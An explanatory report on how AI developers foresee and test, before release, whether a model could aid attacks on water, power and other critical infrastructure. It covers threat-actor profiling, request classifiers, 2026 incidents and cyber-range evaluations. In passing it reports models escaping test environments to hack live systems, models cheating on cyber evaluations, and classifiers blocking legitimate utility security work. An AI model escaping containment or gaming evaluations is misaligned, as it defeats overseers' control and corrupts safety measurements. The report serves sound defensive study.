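# What an AI developer can foresee and test before releasing a model that could be misused against critical infrastructure

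## What is a developer asked to anticipate before releasing a model?

In a pre-release assessment, the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model judges what people might do with it and what harm could follow. This is manageable for a narrow product, because a company that sells software for reading X-rays knows roughly who will buy it and why. The developer of a model that writes programs, answers questions and operates a computer on request knows far less, because the users will be strangers who choose their own purposes. Most will want help with ordinary work, but a few may want to cut off a city's electricity or stop its trains. The developer has to decide, using the evidence it can gather before release, whether the model would help with such attacks and what to do about it.

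Somebody may one day ask a developer's model for help breaking into a town water utility with a treatment plant, some pumps, a storage tank and a small billing office. The developer has probably never heard of this utility. The United States has over 153,000 drinking water systems, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Hinchman, 2026), testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office, the federal audit body.

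### The model and what others add to it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, defines "general-purpose AI" as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks instead of specialising in one function or domain. The European Union's AI Act similarly defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into many different applications (European Commission, *Article 3*).

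The breadth comes from the way developers build these models. In deep learning, the standard method, a computer processes very large amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections in a network, called the model's weights, until the outputs improve. Engineers don't write rules for drafting a letter or finding a flaw in a program, so the developer learns what the model can do largely by trying it out after training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. Training also doesn't separate skills by purpose, so a model that can repair the code behind the utility's billing page can also help someone write malicious code.

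A model's weights are fixed at release unless somebody trains it further, but much else about how it will be used is still open. Users write prompts, the instructions and questions that steer the model. Businesses connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, through a harness, the software that passes results back and forth and keeps the model on a long task. Some customers train it further on their own data. EU law reflects this by distinguishing a general-purpose AI model from an AI system built on one; a company that builds a model into a system is a "downstream provider". The European Commission explains that an AI agent, which carries out tasks with limited human oversight, is usually a system in this sense because it typically contains at least a general-purpose model and some form of interface.

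The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes harnesses built by outsiders that made the underlying models reliably better at software work. A developer judging a model before release therefore has to consider what the model could do for people with better tools than the developer's own testers had.

### What counts as critical infrastructure

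American law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces this wording to a statute that Congress passed shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates federal work in this area, lists sixteen sectors on its *Critical Infrastructure Sectors* page: chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; the defense industrial base; emergency services; energy; financial services; food and agriculture; government services and facilities; healthcare and public health; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste; transportation systems; and water and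 wastewater.

There were still sixteen critical infrastructure sectors in August 2026, when Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reported that the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed adding the AI industry. The number could change, since a presidential order of March 2025 called for a review of the policy behind the list, but as of May 2026 Hinchman knew of no public proposal to alter that policy.

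The European Union defines critical infrastructure by the services it supports. Its 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities, whose definition the AI Act borrows, includes any asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or part of one, that is necessary for an essential service. A service is essential if it is crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment. The directive covers eleven sectors, with separate entries for drinking water and waste water, and for banking and financial market infrastructure. Unlike the American list, it includes space, but it has no separate entries for dams, chemicals, commercial facilities or the defence industry. Each member state then names the "critical entities", the operators whose disruption would have significant effects.

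The American and European definitions can differ on whether a small utility counts as critical infrastructure. Losing one town's water for a week would hardly debilitate the United States, even though the utility belongs to a listed sector. Under the European definition, the utility's pumps seem to qualify if the town's supply depends on them, whether or not the government has named the utility a critical entity. A developer concerned with harm to the public has little reason to prefer the narrower American definition, because the town's residents need the water however the utility is classified.

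### Office networks and control networks

The utility uses information technology (IT) to handle data such as email, customer accounts and bills, and operational technology (OT) to run the plant. In a 2023 security guide, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defined OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment, or that manage devices that do. Hinchman told Congress that OT in a waterworks monitors tank levels, turns pumps on and off, adds chemicals and adjusts the pressure.

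Staff maintain office and plant systems differently because failures have different consequences. An office can usually tolerate a server restart during the working day. A plant may be unable to tolerate even a momentary stop, so its operators plan outages days or weeks ahead and test software changes thoroughly before installing them. NIST estimates that office equipment lasts three to five years. Control equipment often lasts 10 to 15 years, and sometimes longer, so some machines still in use predate modern security features. Office security typically puts confidentiality first, while plant security puts human safety first.

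Someone who steals a billing clerk's password can open the clerk's email and perhaps the customer accounts, but can't yet control the pumps. To change the flow of water, the intruder would still have to get into the control network, which NIST advises operators to protect with its own barriers and user accounts. The intruder would then have to operate specialised equipment, some of it proprietary, and know which change would do damage at that particular plant. The staff might also notice and switch to manual operation, a fallback that NIST recommends designing in.

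Those obstacles are lower at some utilities than the guidance recommends. Hinchman testified that control systems once separate from the internet and office networks increasingly connect to both, and many utilities are short of staff and money. In April, the US Environmental Protection Agency, the FBI, CISA and the National Security Agency warned that Iranian-affiliated attackers had exploited, and in some cases disrupted, OT at American water systems (EPA, 2026). Attackers can also cause trouble without fine control of the equipment. Ransomware, malicious software that locks computers or data until the owner pays, has disrupted water and wastewater systems in California, New Jersey and Nevada and left staff running operations by hand for a time.

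### Misuse and foresight

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes misuse from malfunctions and "systemic" risks. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, such as an intruder who asks for help attacking a waterworks. In a malfunction, the model fails at what an honest user wanted. For example, the waterworks' own engineer might ask for a dosing calculation and get a wrong answer. The remedy in that case is to make the model more reliable. Systemic risks, such as effects on jobs, come from the wide use of AI across society.

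Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security research, distinguish between attackers who use AI and attackers who target an AI system that an infrastructure operator has installed. They think this distinction is too coarse to explain how failures spread from one system to another. It is still useful to a developer considering what others will do with its model, because it separates attackers who use the model from those who tamper with someone's copy of it.

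Some events are hard to classify. Johnson mentions advanced models that escaped their test environments and hacked live internet infrastructure. If no person intended this, it is a malfunction, but the owner of the hacked system has still suffered a break-in.

How much misuse a developer can anticipate depends on whether that means misuse that is possible, foreseeable or likely. It is possible that a model will help someone damage a waterworks if nothing rules it out, and very little can be ruled out for a model with thousands of uses. Such misuse is foreseeable if a careful person in the developer's position, with the knowledge available at the time, would have expected something of the kind (negligence law has its own, more detailed test). It is likely only if its probability is high. Foreseeable events are often unlikely. A builder foresees that a house may catch fire and adds a second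 exit, even though most houses never burn, and can do so without knowing how a fire would start. Similarly, a developer might foresee that criminals will ask its model for help breaking into utilities without knowing who they will be, which town they will choose or whether any of them will succeed.

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so an unlikely event can still be a serious risk if it would leave a city without water. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" of an AI system as use outside its intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. This definition is partly circular because it relies on the word "foreseeable". It also assumes that the system has an intended purpose, which the provider sets out in instructions, sales material and technical documents.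 That works well for the X-ray software, but far fewer uses fall outside the intended purpose of a model meant for almost anything.

### Capability, safeguards and harm

Before releasing a model, a developer can examine what it can do, whether its safeguards hold, and what harm would follow if someone got its help. Answering each of these questions requires a different kind of evidence.

Capability is what the model can do with its safeguards reduced or absent. Testers give it tasks, such as finding flaws in a program or working through a simulated network, and record how far it gets. For an attack on a waterworks, the useful measure is uplift, which is how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do with a search engine, existing tools and some skill. A model might explain clearly how pumps work and still provide no uplift, because a textbook does the same. A developer that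 found no hazardous capabilities might be able to end its assessment there, by making what a 2024 California bill called a positive safety determination.

Safeguards are measures that keep a capable model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and monitoring accounts. Developers test them by red-teaming, in which testers act as determined users and look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the protections. The UK AI Security Institute tests capabilities and safeguards separately. This separation is useful because a model's refusal to help attack a waterworks is evidence about its safeguards, but not about whether it could have helped. A high score on a capability test also doesn't show whether an ordinary user could get the same help once the safeguards are on.

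Harm depends mostly on factors outside the developer's company, including whether someone attempts an attack, how well the utility has separated its networks, whether its staff can take over by hand in minutes or days, and who relies on the water. Hinchman pointed out that hospitals need water for patient care and power stations need it for steam and cooling, so trouble at a waterworks can spread to other services.

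For a given kind of attack, expected harm per year is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success. The model's contribution is the difference between expected harm with the model available and without it. To take invented numbers, if ten people a year each try once to disrupt a small utility, one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and a success costs $5 million, the expected loss is $500,000 a year. If a model drew in ten more attackers and raised the success rate to three in a hundred, the expected loss would rise to $3 million a year, and the model would account for $2.5 million of it.

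Capability tests help estimate how often attacks would succeed, and red-teaming helps estimate how many attackers could get the model's help. Neither shows how many attacks would be attempted or how much harm a successful one would do, so for those estimates the developer has to rely on people who know the utilities and the attackers. Releasing the model could even reduce the expected harm, if utilities used it to find and repair their weaknesses first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI.

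### Three forms of release

In a general release, anyone who signs up can use the model through a website, an app or an API, while the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls. The developer can therefore watch for suspicious requests, tighten filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. It may learn of an attack on a waterworks too late to prevent it, but it can still refuse the attacker further help.

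In a limited release, the developer chooses who gets access, such as security firms, government testers or utilities. It knows who these users are and can set terms for them. It has far fewer strangers to consider, but an approved user may still be dishonest or let a password leak.

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model, study it and train it further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that researchers and businesses gain a good deal from this, particularly those with less money. It also warns that nobody can recall such a model, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run it where no one is monitoring. A filter on the developer's servers has no effect on copies running elsewhere. If a developer learned a month after release that its model gave real help to people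 attacking small water utilities, it could switch off a hosted model the same day. If the model were open-weight, the developer could warn the utilities but could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded.

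## How many possible targets are there, and can they be grouped?

A developer that tried to consider every possible target would need a very long list of sites for American waterworks alone. Hinchman told Congress there are over 153,000 drinking water systems. EPA's *Basic Information about Your Drinking Water* gives approximately 150,000 and its *Drinking Water Data & Tools Guide* more than 145,000, although the agency updated the two web pages only nine days apart in March 2026. About 49,000 of the systems are community systems, which supply residents year-round. The rest serve places such as schools and campsites.

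There are fewer power plants. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2023) counted about 12,538 at the end of 2022, excluding those with less than one megawatt of generating capacity. Those plants had 25,378 generators, so counting each generator as a separate target would roughly double the total.

### A count for two sectors

Suppose that a scenario consists of one site, one kind of attacker and one way of using the model. The number of scenarios is then:

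sites × kinds of attacker × ways of using the model

The lower water figure and the power plants add up to 157,538 sites. Thapa and colleagues distinguish five kinds of attacker: opportunists, attackers with help from an insider, criminal groups, hacktivists (hackers with a political cause) and state-sponsored groups. In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a list of ways of using a model, with 18 entries under the two headings that the company considers most dangerous. Multiplying 157,538 sites by 5 kinds of attacker and 18 uses gives about 14.2 million scenarios.

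That covers parts of two of the sixteen American sectors, and it omits sewage works, pipelines and substations. If each of the other fourteen sectors had just 10,000 sites, an invented figure, the total would rise to about 26.8 million. An analyst working 2,000 hours a year and spending one minute on each of the original 14.2 million would take 118 years to finish.

A computer could run through 14 million lines quickly. The bigger difficulty is that the list has no natural end, because an attack usually takes several steps and the attacker may want different help with each. If an attacker used the model three times, with any of the 18 kinds of help each time, there would be 5,832 possible sequences instead of 18, and the total would pass 4.5 billion lines. An attack could also take more than three steps. Each line would also contain almost no detail, since the developer doesn't know how a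 given utility has arranged its networks, what equipment it runs or how long its tank would last.

### Grouping by harm

Most of these scenarios differ in ways that don't affect the developer's decision. If a model can help someone interfere with a pump in Ohio, it can probably help with the same type of pump in Kansas, so the developer needs to examine that ability only once.

The scenarios can be grouped by what goes wrong. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, a joint warning to operators from NSA, CISA, FBI, the Department of Energy (DOE) and EPA dated 19 August 2026, provides a starting list. A PLC, or programmable logic controller, is a small industrial computer that runs equipment such as pumps and valves. The warning lists six possible results of unauthorised access to one: interrupted processes, safety incidents, damaged equipment with long downtime, loss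 of sensitive data, knock-on effects in connected systems, and breaches of regulations. The last is mainly a legal problem for the operator, which leaves five harms of more direct concern to the public.

These harms overlap, since a damaged pump also interrupts the supply, but separating them helps a developer work out what an attacker would need from the model. Locking the billing office's computers for ransom takes no knowledge of water treatment. An intruder who wanted to make the water unsafe would have to understand the chemistry, the controls and the alarms that might reveal the change. A model could therefore help substantially with the ransom attack but add little to an attempt to make the water unsafe.

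### Grouping by attacker

A model that explains basic programming may help a beginner a great deal but a professional very little, so the developer also needs some idea of who is asking. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, examined the published safety policies of twelve developers and collected every description of an attacker. Five of the twelve describe no cyber attacker. Others use phrases such as "low-skilled actor" without saying what the skill level means. The policy of the start-up Magic is unusually specific. It describes a malicious person with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing, who has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

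Zhang proposes describing every attacker by the same six attributes, with open-weight models chiefly in mind because their developers can't correct a mistake after release:

- technical sophistication, meaning skill in running and altering AI models
- prior knowledge of the harmful field, such as hacking
- organisation, from a lone actor to an institution
- infrastructure the attacker already has
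- money, from under $1,000 to over $10 million
- time, from less than a day to more than six months

Infrastructure has four levels and the other five attributes have five each, which makes 12,500 possible profiles (5 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 5 × 5). Using the scheme as a full list of attackers would raise the number of scenarios from 14.2 million to about 35 billion. Its practical use is to make a developer choose a few profiles and state them before testing begins.

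One of Zhang's worked examples is a criminal group of five people with informal leadership, between $50,000 and $1 million, and up to a week to get results. They are good with AI tools but know little about their target. A useful test for this group checks whether the model speeds up their research and lowers the expertise they need. Zhang contrasts them with a lone, radicalised microbiology graduate who has almost no money but several months to work. That person already has the knowledge and would want help with planning. Labelling both "moderately capable" would hide that they need different tests.

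Past cases give some guidance on which profiles to choose. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. These plots were mostly physical attacks, however, and Zhang acknowledges that there is much less evidence about expensive operations.

The scheme fits infrastructure imperfectly because none of its six attributes records knowledge of a particular plant, although the infrastructure levels do allow for insider access. A dismissed waterworks engineer might score near the bottom for hacking and for skill with AI, yet know which valve to target. The scheme also describes what attackers can do but not how many of them want to do it, so it can't provide the number of attempts needed to estimate expected harm.

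### Grouping by request

A developer that hosts its own model sees the requests the model receives, but it usually has to guess who the attacker is and what the harm would be. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories in a list it wrote to explain the classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5. These classifiers are separate AI systems that run alongside the model and block dangerous requests.

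| Category | Examples that concern infrastructure | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Manipulating power, water, oil and gas, transport or medical devices by digital means | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Security assessments of industrial control systems, telephone networks or payment systems | Block it until the company can better limit access to legitimate users |
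| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Installing security updates, analysing logs, planning for disasters | Allow it, apart from errors |

Sabotage of physical processes is in the prohibited category because it is far more useful to attackers than to defenders. A security assessment of a control system is in the next category down, since professionals do this work for utilities every week. Anthropic says the legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. The classifiers can't yet establish that reliably, so the company expects to block both. The classifiers would therefore block a small utility that wanted the model's help checking its own controllers, and small utilities are the least able to hire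 a specialist instead.

In the low-risk category, the classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this "safety margin" wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin reduces the harm from misjudged requests, but it also blocks more requests from honest users.

Some of the boundaries will move as other models improve. Anthropic counts finding a software flaw as high-risk if other widely available models couldn't easily find it, and as low-risk if they could. Once those models can easily find the flaw, the same request becomes low-risk, even though neither Anthropic's model nor the flaw has changed.

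Sorting requests one at a time can also miss an attack that is spread across several. An intruder might first ask for public information about a utility, which is low-risk, and then for help tricking a clerk into revealing a password. Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover scams that involve no malicious software, although other filters may. Only the last step, interfering with the utility's pumps, would be plainly prohibited, and by then the intruder might not need the model.

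Five harms, five kinds of attacker and the two most dangerous categories of request give the developer 50 combinations to consider instead of 14.2 million scenarios. A team of specialists could discuss all 50 in a few weeks, discard those that make no sense and design tests for the rest.

### What grouping leaves out

Two hypothetical towns run the same controllers. One has two days of water in a raised tank and staff who regularly practise working the pumps by hand. The other has a few hours' supply, one operator on duty and a hospital at the end of the main pipe. An attacker could send the model the same request about either town and get the same answer. Residents of the first town might never notice the attack, but the hospital in the second might have to move its patients.

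Grouping both towns in one category loses this difference. Thapa and colleagues conclude that techniques developed against office systems may carry over to industrial ones, but that using them effectively still requires understanding the physical process and "site-specific engineering context". They also describe how problems can spread from one service to another through a physical connection, shared data, a shared location or some less visible dependence.

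There is little research on how failures spread from one system to another. Of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues retained for their review, they used 157 for evidence about what AI adds to attack and defence, and only 23 for evidence about these failures. They caution that the numbers reflect what researchers have written about, not how often events happen. Still, a developer would find much less evidence for estimating the damage from a successful attack than for estimating a model's skill.

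A developer needs to analyze each type of controller only once, but if a thousand utilities use the same type, a working attack might succeed at many of them. The harm may then be hundreds of times greater than at one site. It therefore helps to record roughly how many sites a category contains, even when nobody can name them all.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Some critics think this effort is misdirected. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by examining a model alone. Whether an answer does harm depends on how and where someone uses it. The model receives only the request, and a user with bad intentions can leave out anything revealing. Since the model can't distinguish a harmful request from an innocent one that looks the same, refusing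 both is the only sure way to prevent the harm.

Their main example is the phishing email, a message that tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The message may be an ordinary note about a deadline, because the malicious part is the web page or file, which the model is never given. A model that refused to write anything that could serve as a phishing email would have to refuse to write emails. Their argument allows exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

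They conclude that the main defences should be where attackers use a model's output. Against phishing, these include email scanners and lists of dangerous links. They still consider red-teaming useful as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. But they say it can't establish whether someone could misuse a model, because the answer is always yes.

This view has a long history in engineering. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that safety engineers traditionally assess a system in the setting where it will operate. For a self-driving car, that includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. The paper calls this "downstream" safety and contrasts it with "upstream" work on advanced AI, which examines a general model apart from any particular application.

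O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replied that some precautions make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its surroundings, so a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. The argument can go further for infrastructure, because a developer can foresee a class of harm without knowing which site would be attacked.

For example, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, Claude Mythos Preview stood out less for finding software flaws than for exploiting them without human direction, potentially within minutes or hours of discovery. Anthropic said that because of this risk it did not plan to make the model generally available, a decision it could make without knowing which company or utility an attacker would choose.

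How well each position holds up depends on the request. A student, a plant operator and an attacker could all use the same words to ask how a waterworks adds chlorine, and Narayanan and Kapoor are clearly right that the model can't tell them apart. They are largely right about security assessments too. Anthropic concedes this in its own policy, which makes the answer depend on who is asking. Blocking everyone is the overcautious refusal that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

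The argument is weaker when few people need the help. Marketing departments need emails every day, so refusing to write them would be absurd. Far fewer people need a working attack on a newly discovered flaw, and many of those who do could identify themselves to the developer. Refusing everyone else would then block far fewer legitimate uses. The paper makes a similar point about sexual images, where it argues that a blanket refusal is worth the lost uses.

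This reply is weak if the class of harm is too broad. Nearly every capable model, and even a search engine, could be used against a utility, so foreseeing that gives no reason to treat one release differently from another. A class of harm is useful when it is narrow enough to apply to some models and not others. Mythos seems to meet this condition, since its ability to exploit vulnerabilities autonomously was the reason for treating it differently.

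Narayanan and Kapoor recommend assessing marginal risk, the risk a new model adds beyond that of existing models and other technology. In 2024 they reported that using open models to find software flaws automatically posed a low marginal risk. By July 2026 Anthropic was trying to withhold the flaws that only its newest model could find. A judgement of marginal risk can therefore become outdated within two years, so the developer has to reassess it for each model.

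The dispute is narrower than the two titles suggest. Without choosing a particular town as the target, testers can measure how well a model finds and exploits flaws, but not how much damage an attack would do. So a developer has good reason to test the model before release, but can't call it safe on those results alone.

### The attacks of 2026

Until recently, much of this discussion relied on hypothetical cases. In July 2026, federal agencies said that hackers linked to Iran were targeting industrial controllers from several manufacturers (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*). In early August, dozens of water utilities across at least 12 states reported intrusions, allegedly by Iranian actors. Jones (2026, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*) described growing support for stricter oversight of utilities and more money to protect them.

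The known effects were limited. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the hackers changed the water pressure in some towns and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. It also cited a report in the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a power plant in the United Kingdom, which then shut down for four days. The newspaper said the attack did not affect the country's wider power supply. As of late August, the type of plant and the devices involved were not public.

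The joint advisory of 19 August is the main official evidence about AI. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA reported that attackers were using AI to write short programs for breaking into one manufacturer's controllers, and were disguising these programs as ordinary monitoring tools. The attackers worked from public information and looked for equipment that was reachable from the internet and was out of date or otherwise poorly protected. The sectors they targeted most were critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities.

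The agencies judged that the attackers were probably exploring these systems and preparing for later disruption. Sabin noted that the equipment in the advisory had also played a key role in the attacks on water systems, which makes a connection plausible. But the advisory doesn't name the attackers or say that AI-written scripts changed water pressure, and it doesn't attribute the boil-water notices or the British shutdown to AI. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that he had medium confidence that the same attacker was behind the American and British incidents, but his assessment doesn't cover the tools used.

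According to the agencies, AI is "dramatically reducing" the time and expertise that attackers need to write working scripts, but they gave no figures for how long the work takes with and without it. Specialists who spoke to Sabin gave similar accounts. Mueller said that attackers might once have had to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could target it. Diana Kelley of Noma Security said that AI makes existing weaknesses easier to exploit. Both work for companies that sell security, and neither provided measurements.

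The advisory also doesn't identify the AI model, so nobody can say whether a developer's safeguards failed, whether the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own computers, or whether each request looked harmless by itself. Confirming that a particular model was used would require evidence such as a developer's account records or files from the attackers' machines. A script alone may not be enough, because several models can write similar code and people edit the output.

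### Where attacks cluster

The attackers in the advisory searched for controllers that were reachable through the internet and had old software or weak passwords, so they weren't choosing freely among 157,538 sites. If most real attacks are like this, a developer might concentrate on the common case of a person of modest skill who wants help exploiting a known weakness in exposed equipment.

There is good reason to give that case priority. It matches the official description of an actual campaign, and developers can test for it by measuring how much faster such a person gets a working result with the model than without it. Operators can also reduce the risk without any change to the model by disconnecting the controller from the internet, whatever their share of the legal responsibility.

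The public record probably exaggerates the clustering, however, because investigators notice clumsy intrusions into exposed equipment more easily than careful ones into well-defended networks. We can't yet tell whether the British case fits the pattern, because the devices are unknown. Past attacks also reflect what attackers had the skill and time to do. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, told Greig that the barrier "used to be expertise" and is now time, and that the time is getting shorter. If a model reduces the skill or time needed to attack harder targets, some attackers will move on to them, and its developer should expect the old pattern to change.

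Clustering also doesn't produce a usable list of sites. If one site in fifty were exposed (again an invented figure), about 3,150 waterworks and power plants would remain, with nearly 284,000 scenarios. The developer wouldn't know which sites they were, and the agencies warned that some owners wouldn't know either, because outside contractors may have remote access to their equipment.

Rare cases also matter if they would be severe enough. The United States had 57 nuclear power plants in March 2026, according to EIA's *How many power plants are in the United States?*, few enough to list individually. These plants may be far harder to attack than a small waterworks, but the developer still has to consider them. It can reasonably put most of its testing into the common cases and ask specialists whether the model changes anything about the severe ones.

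The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), by Stephen Casper and his co-authors, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major terrorist attack using AI may happen, whether by cyber, biological or chemical means. It also examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack, and presents two hypothetical scenarios. Before a release, a developer could likewise write down which attackers it expects, what help they will want and which equipment they will target, then compare that record with the incidents that follow.

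## What do tests of attack ability measure, and what have they found?

Once a developer has chosen which attackers and harms to consider, it has to find out how much its model could help those attackers cause those harms. Tests for this range from written questions to trials with human volunteers. The simplest tests are cheap and cover many skills. The most realistic ones more closely resemble what an intruder at a waterworks would have to do, but they cost more, and each covers only the few situations its designers have built.

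### Questions and puzzles

In a knowledge test, the model answers a fixed set of questions and testers mark the answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one for chemistry and one for biology. People with doctorates scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology, and models have outscored them in biology since 2024. A similar test for infrastructure might ask how a plant doses chlorine or what a controller does when it loses its connection. A good score would show that the model knows facts an attacker might need, but not that it could use them on a working network.

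Hacking puzzles test whether a model can act on what it knows. In a capture-the-flag challenge, testers hide a piece of text, the "flag", in a small computer system with a deliberate weakness. The model gets tools and has to find the weakness, exploit it and retrieve the flag. Marking requires little judgement, because the model either produces the right text or doesn't.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes AISI's set of 96 of these narrow tasks. AISI grades them by the expertise a person would typically need to solve them. The easiest suit someone with a technical job but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst. "Apprentice" tasks call for one to three years of security experience, "practitioner" tasks for three to ten, and "expert" tasks for more than ten. In early 2024 the best models completed just over 10% of apprentice tasks, and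 by late 2025 they completed about half. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that a year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert tasks.

AISI also converts these results into a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Length is measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks similar to those in the suite that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Doubling every eight months nearly triples the horizon in a year, while doubling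 every 4.7 months increases it almost sixfold. AISI warns that the curve describes past results and should not be read as a forecast.

The next two models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did better than either trend predicted, and the tasks were no longer hard enough to measure their full ability. Only six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too once AISI lifted its limit on computing. When a model solves nearly every task, the test can show that it handles tasks that hard, but not how much harder a task it could handle. The task times also involve some guesswork, because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

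Puzzles that test separate skills don't show whether a model can combine those skills in an attack. An intruder in the utility's billing office has to look around, decide what to try, remember what has already failed and recover from mistakes, possibly for days. The testing company Irregular explains in *CyScenarioBench* that models commonly do well at individual tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or repair their own errors.

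### The corporate network and the cooling tower

A cyber range tests the whole sequence of attack steps. AISI's specialists build a simulated network of computers and services and plant weaknesses in it, arranged so that exploiting each one lets the attacker reach the next. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and works without human help.

The first of AISI's two main ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a company's office network. It has about 20 computers in four separate sections, and the attack takes 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the entire network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The second, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system in seven steps. It is closer to the waterworks problem, but it also contains ordinary office IT that the model has to get through.

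Testers count the steps completed and the attempts that reach the end. In the tests AISI reported in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps on the corporate range and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It did not complete Cooling Tower.

AISI cautioned that this failure did not necessarily show that Mythos Preview was bad at attacking OT, because the model got stuck on the IT sections of the range. The test therefore revealed very little about its skill with industrial equipment.

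In May, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. It had also completed the corporate range in 6 of 10, twice as often as in April. AISI states that the May tests used a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, which it had received after the first round of tests.

| Model tested | Reported | Corporate range completed | Cooling Tower completed |
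|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | Never | Never |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview on the corporate range could be partly luck. Nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, and if the versions were equally able, the newer one would still get six or more of those nine successes about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is harder to attribute to luck, because no model had completed that range before.

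AISI concluded that a large jump in ability can happen without a new model release. This is awkward for developers because training often continues during testing, so results from a version a few weeks old may no longer apply to the model that customers will get. Anyone who took the April result to mean that Mythos Preview couldn't attack an industrial system would have had to withdraw that conclusion in May.

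The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, has since got about as far through the corporate range as Claude Opus 4.5 had, and Kimi K3, whose weights are also now public, finished it in one attempt out of ten, as TechInformed reported in *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

### How far the range results carry

AISI cautions that the simulated networks have no active defenders and lack many of the security tools that a real company would run. The model is also not penalized for actions that would set off alarms, and it starts with access that a real intruder would first have to gain. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it was inside. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

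A range without defenders is a poor imitation of a large bank, which has people watching its network all night. It is closer to reality for a small waterworks, which may have nobody watching at all. The simulated plant is still a serious simplification, because a real one has its own mixture of equipment and an operator who may notice that a tank is draining.

When a model stops at step 11, the record doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long task. The difference matters to a developer because a person supervising the model could help with the second problem. AISI treats comparisons between models on its ranges as weaker evidence than comparisons on its puzzles because it has so few ranges.

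Testers also need to check a model's successes. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model reaches the goal by a route that exists only because of how testers built the exercise, its score may overstate what it could do elsewhere.

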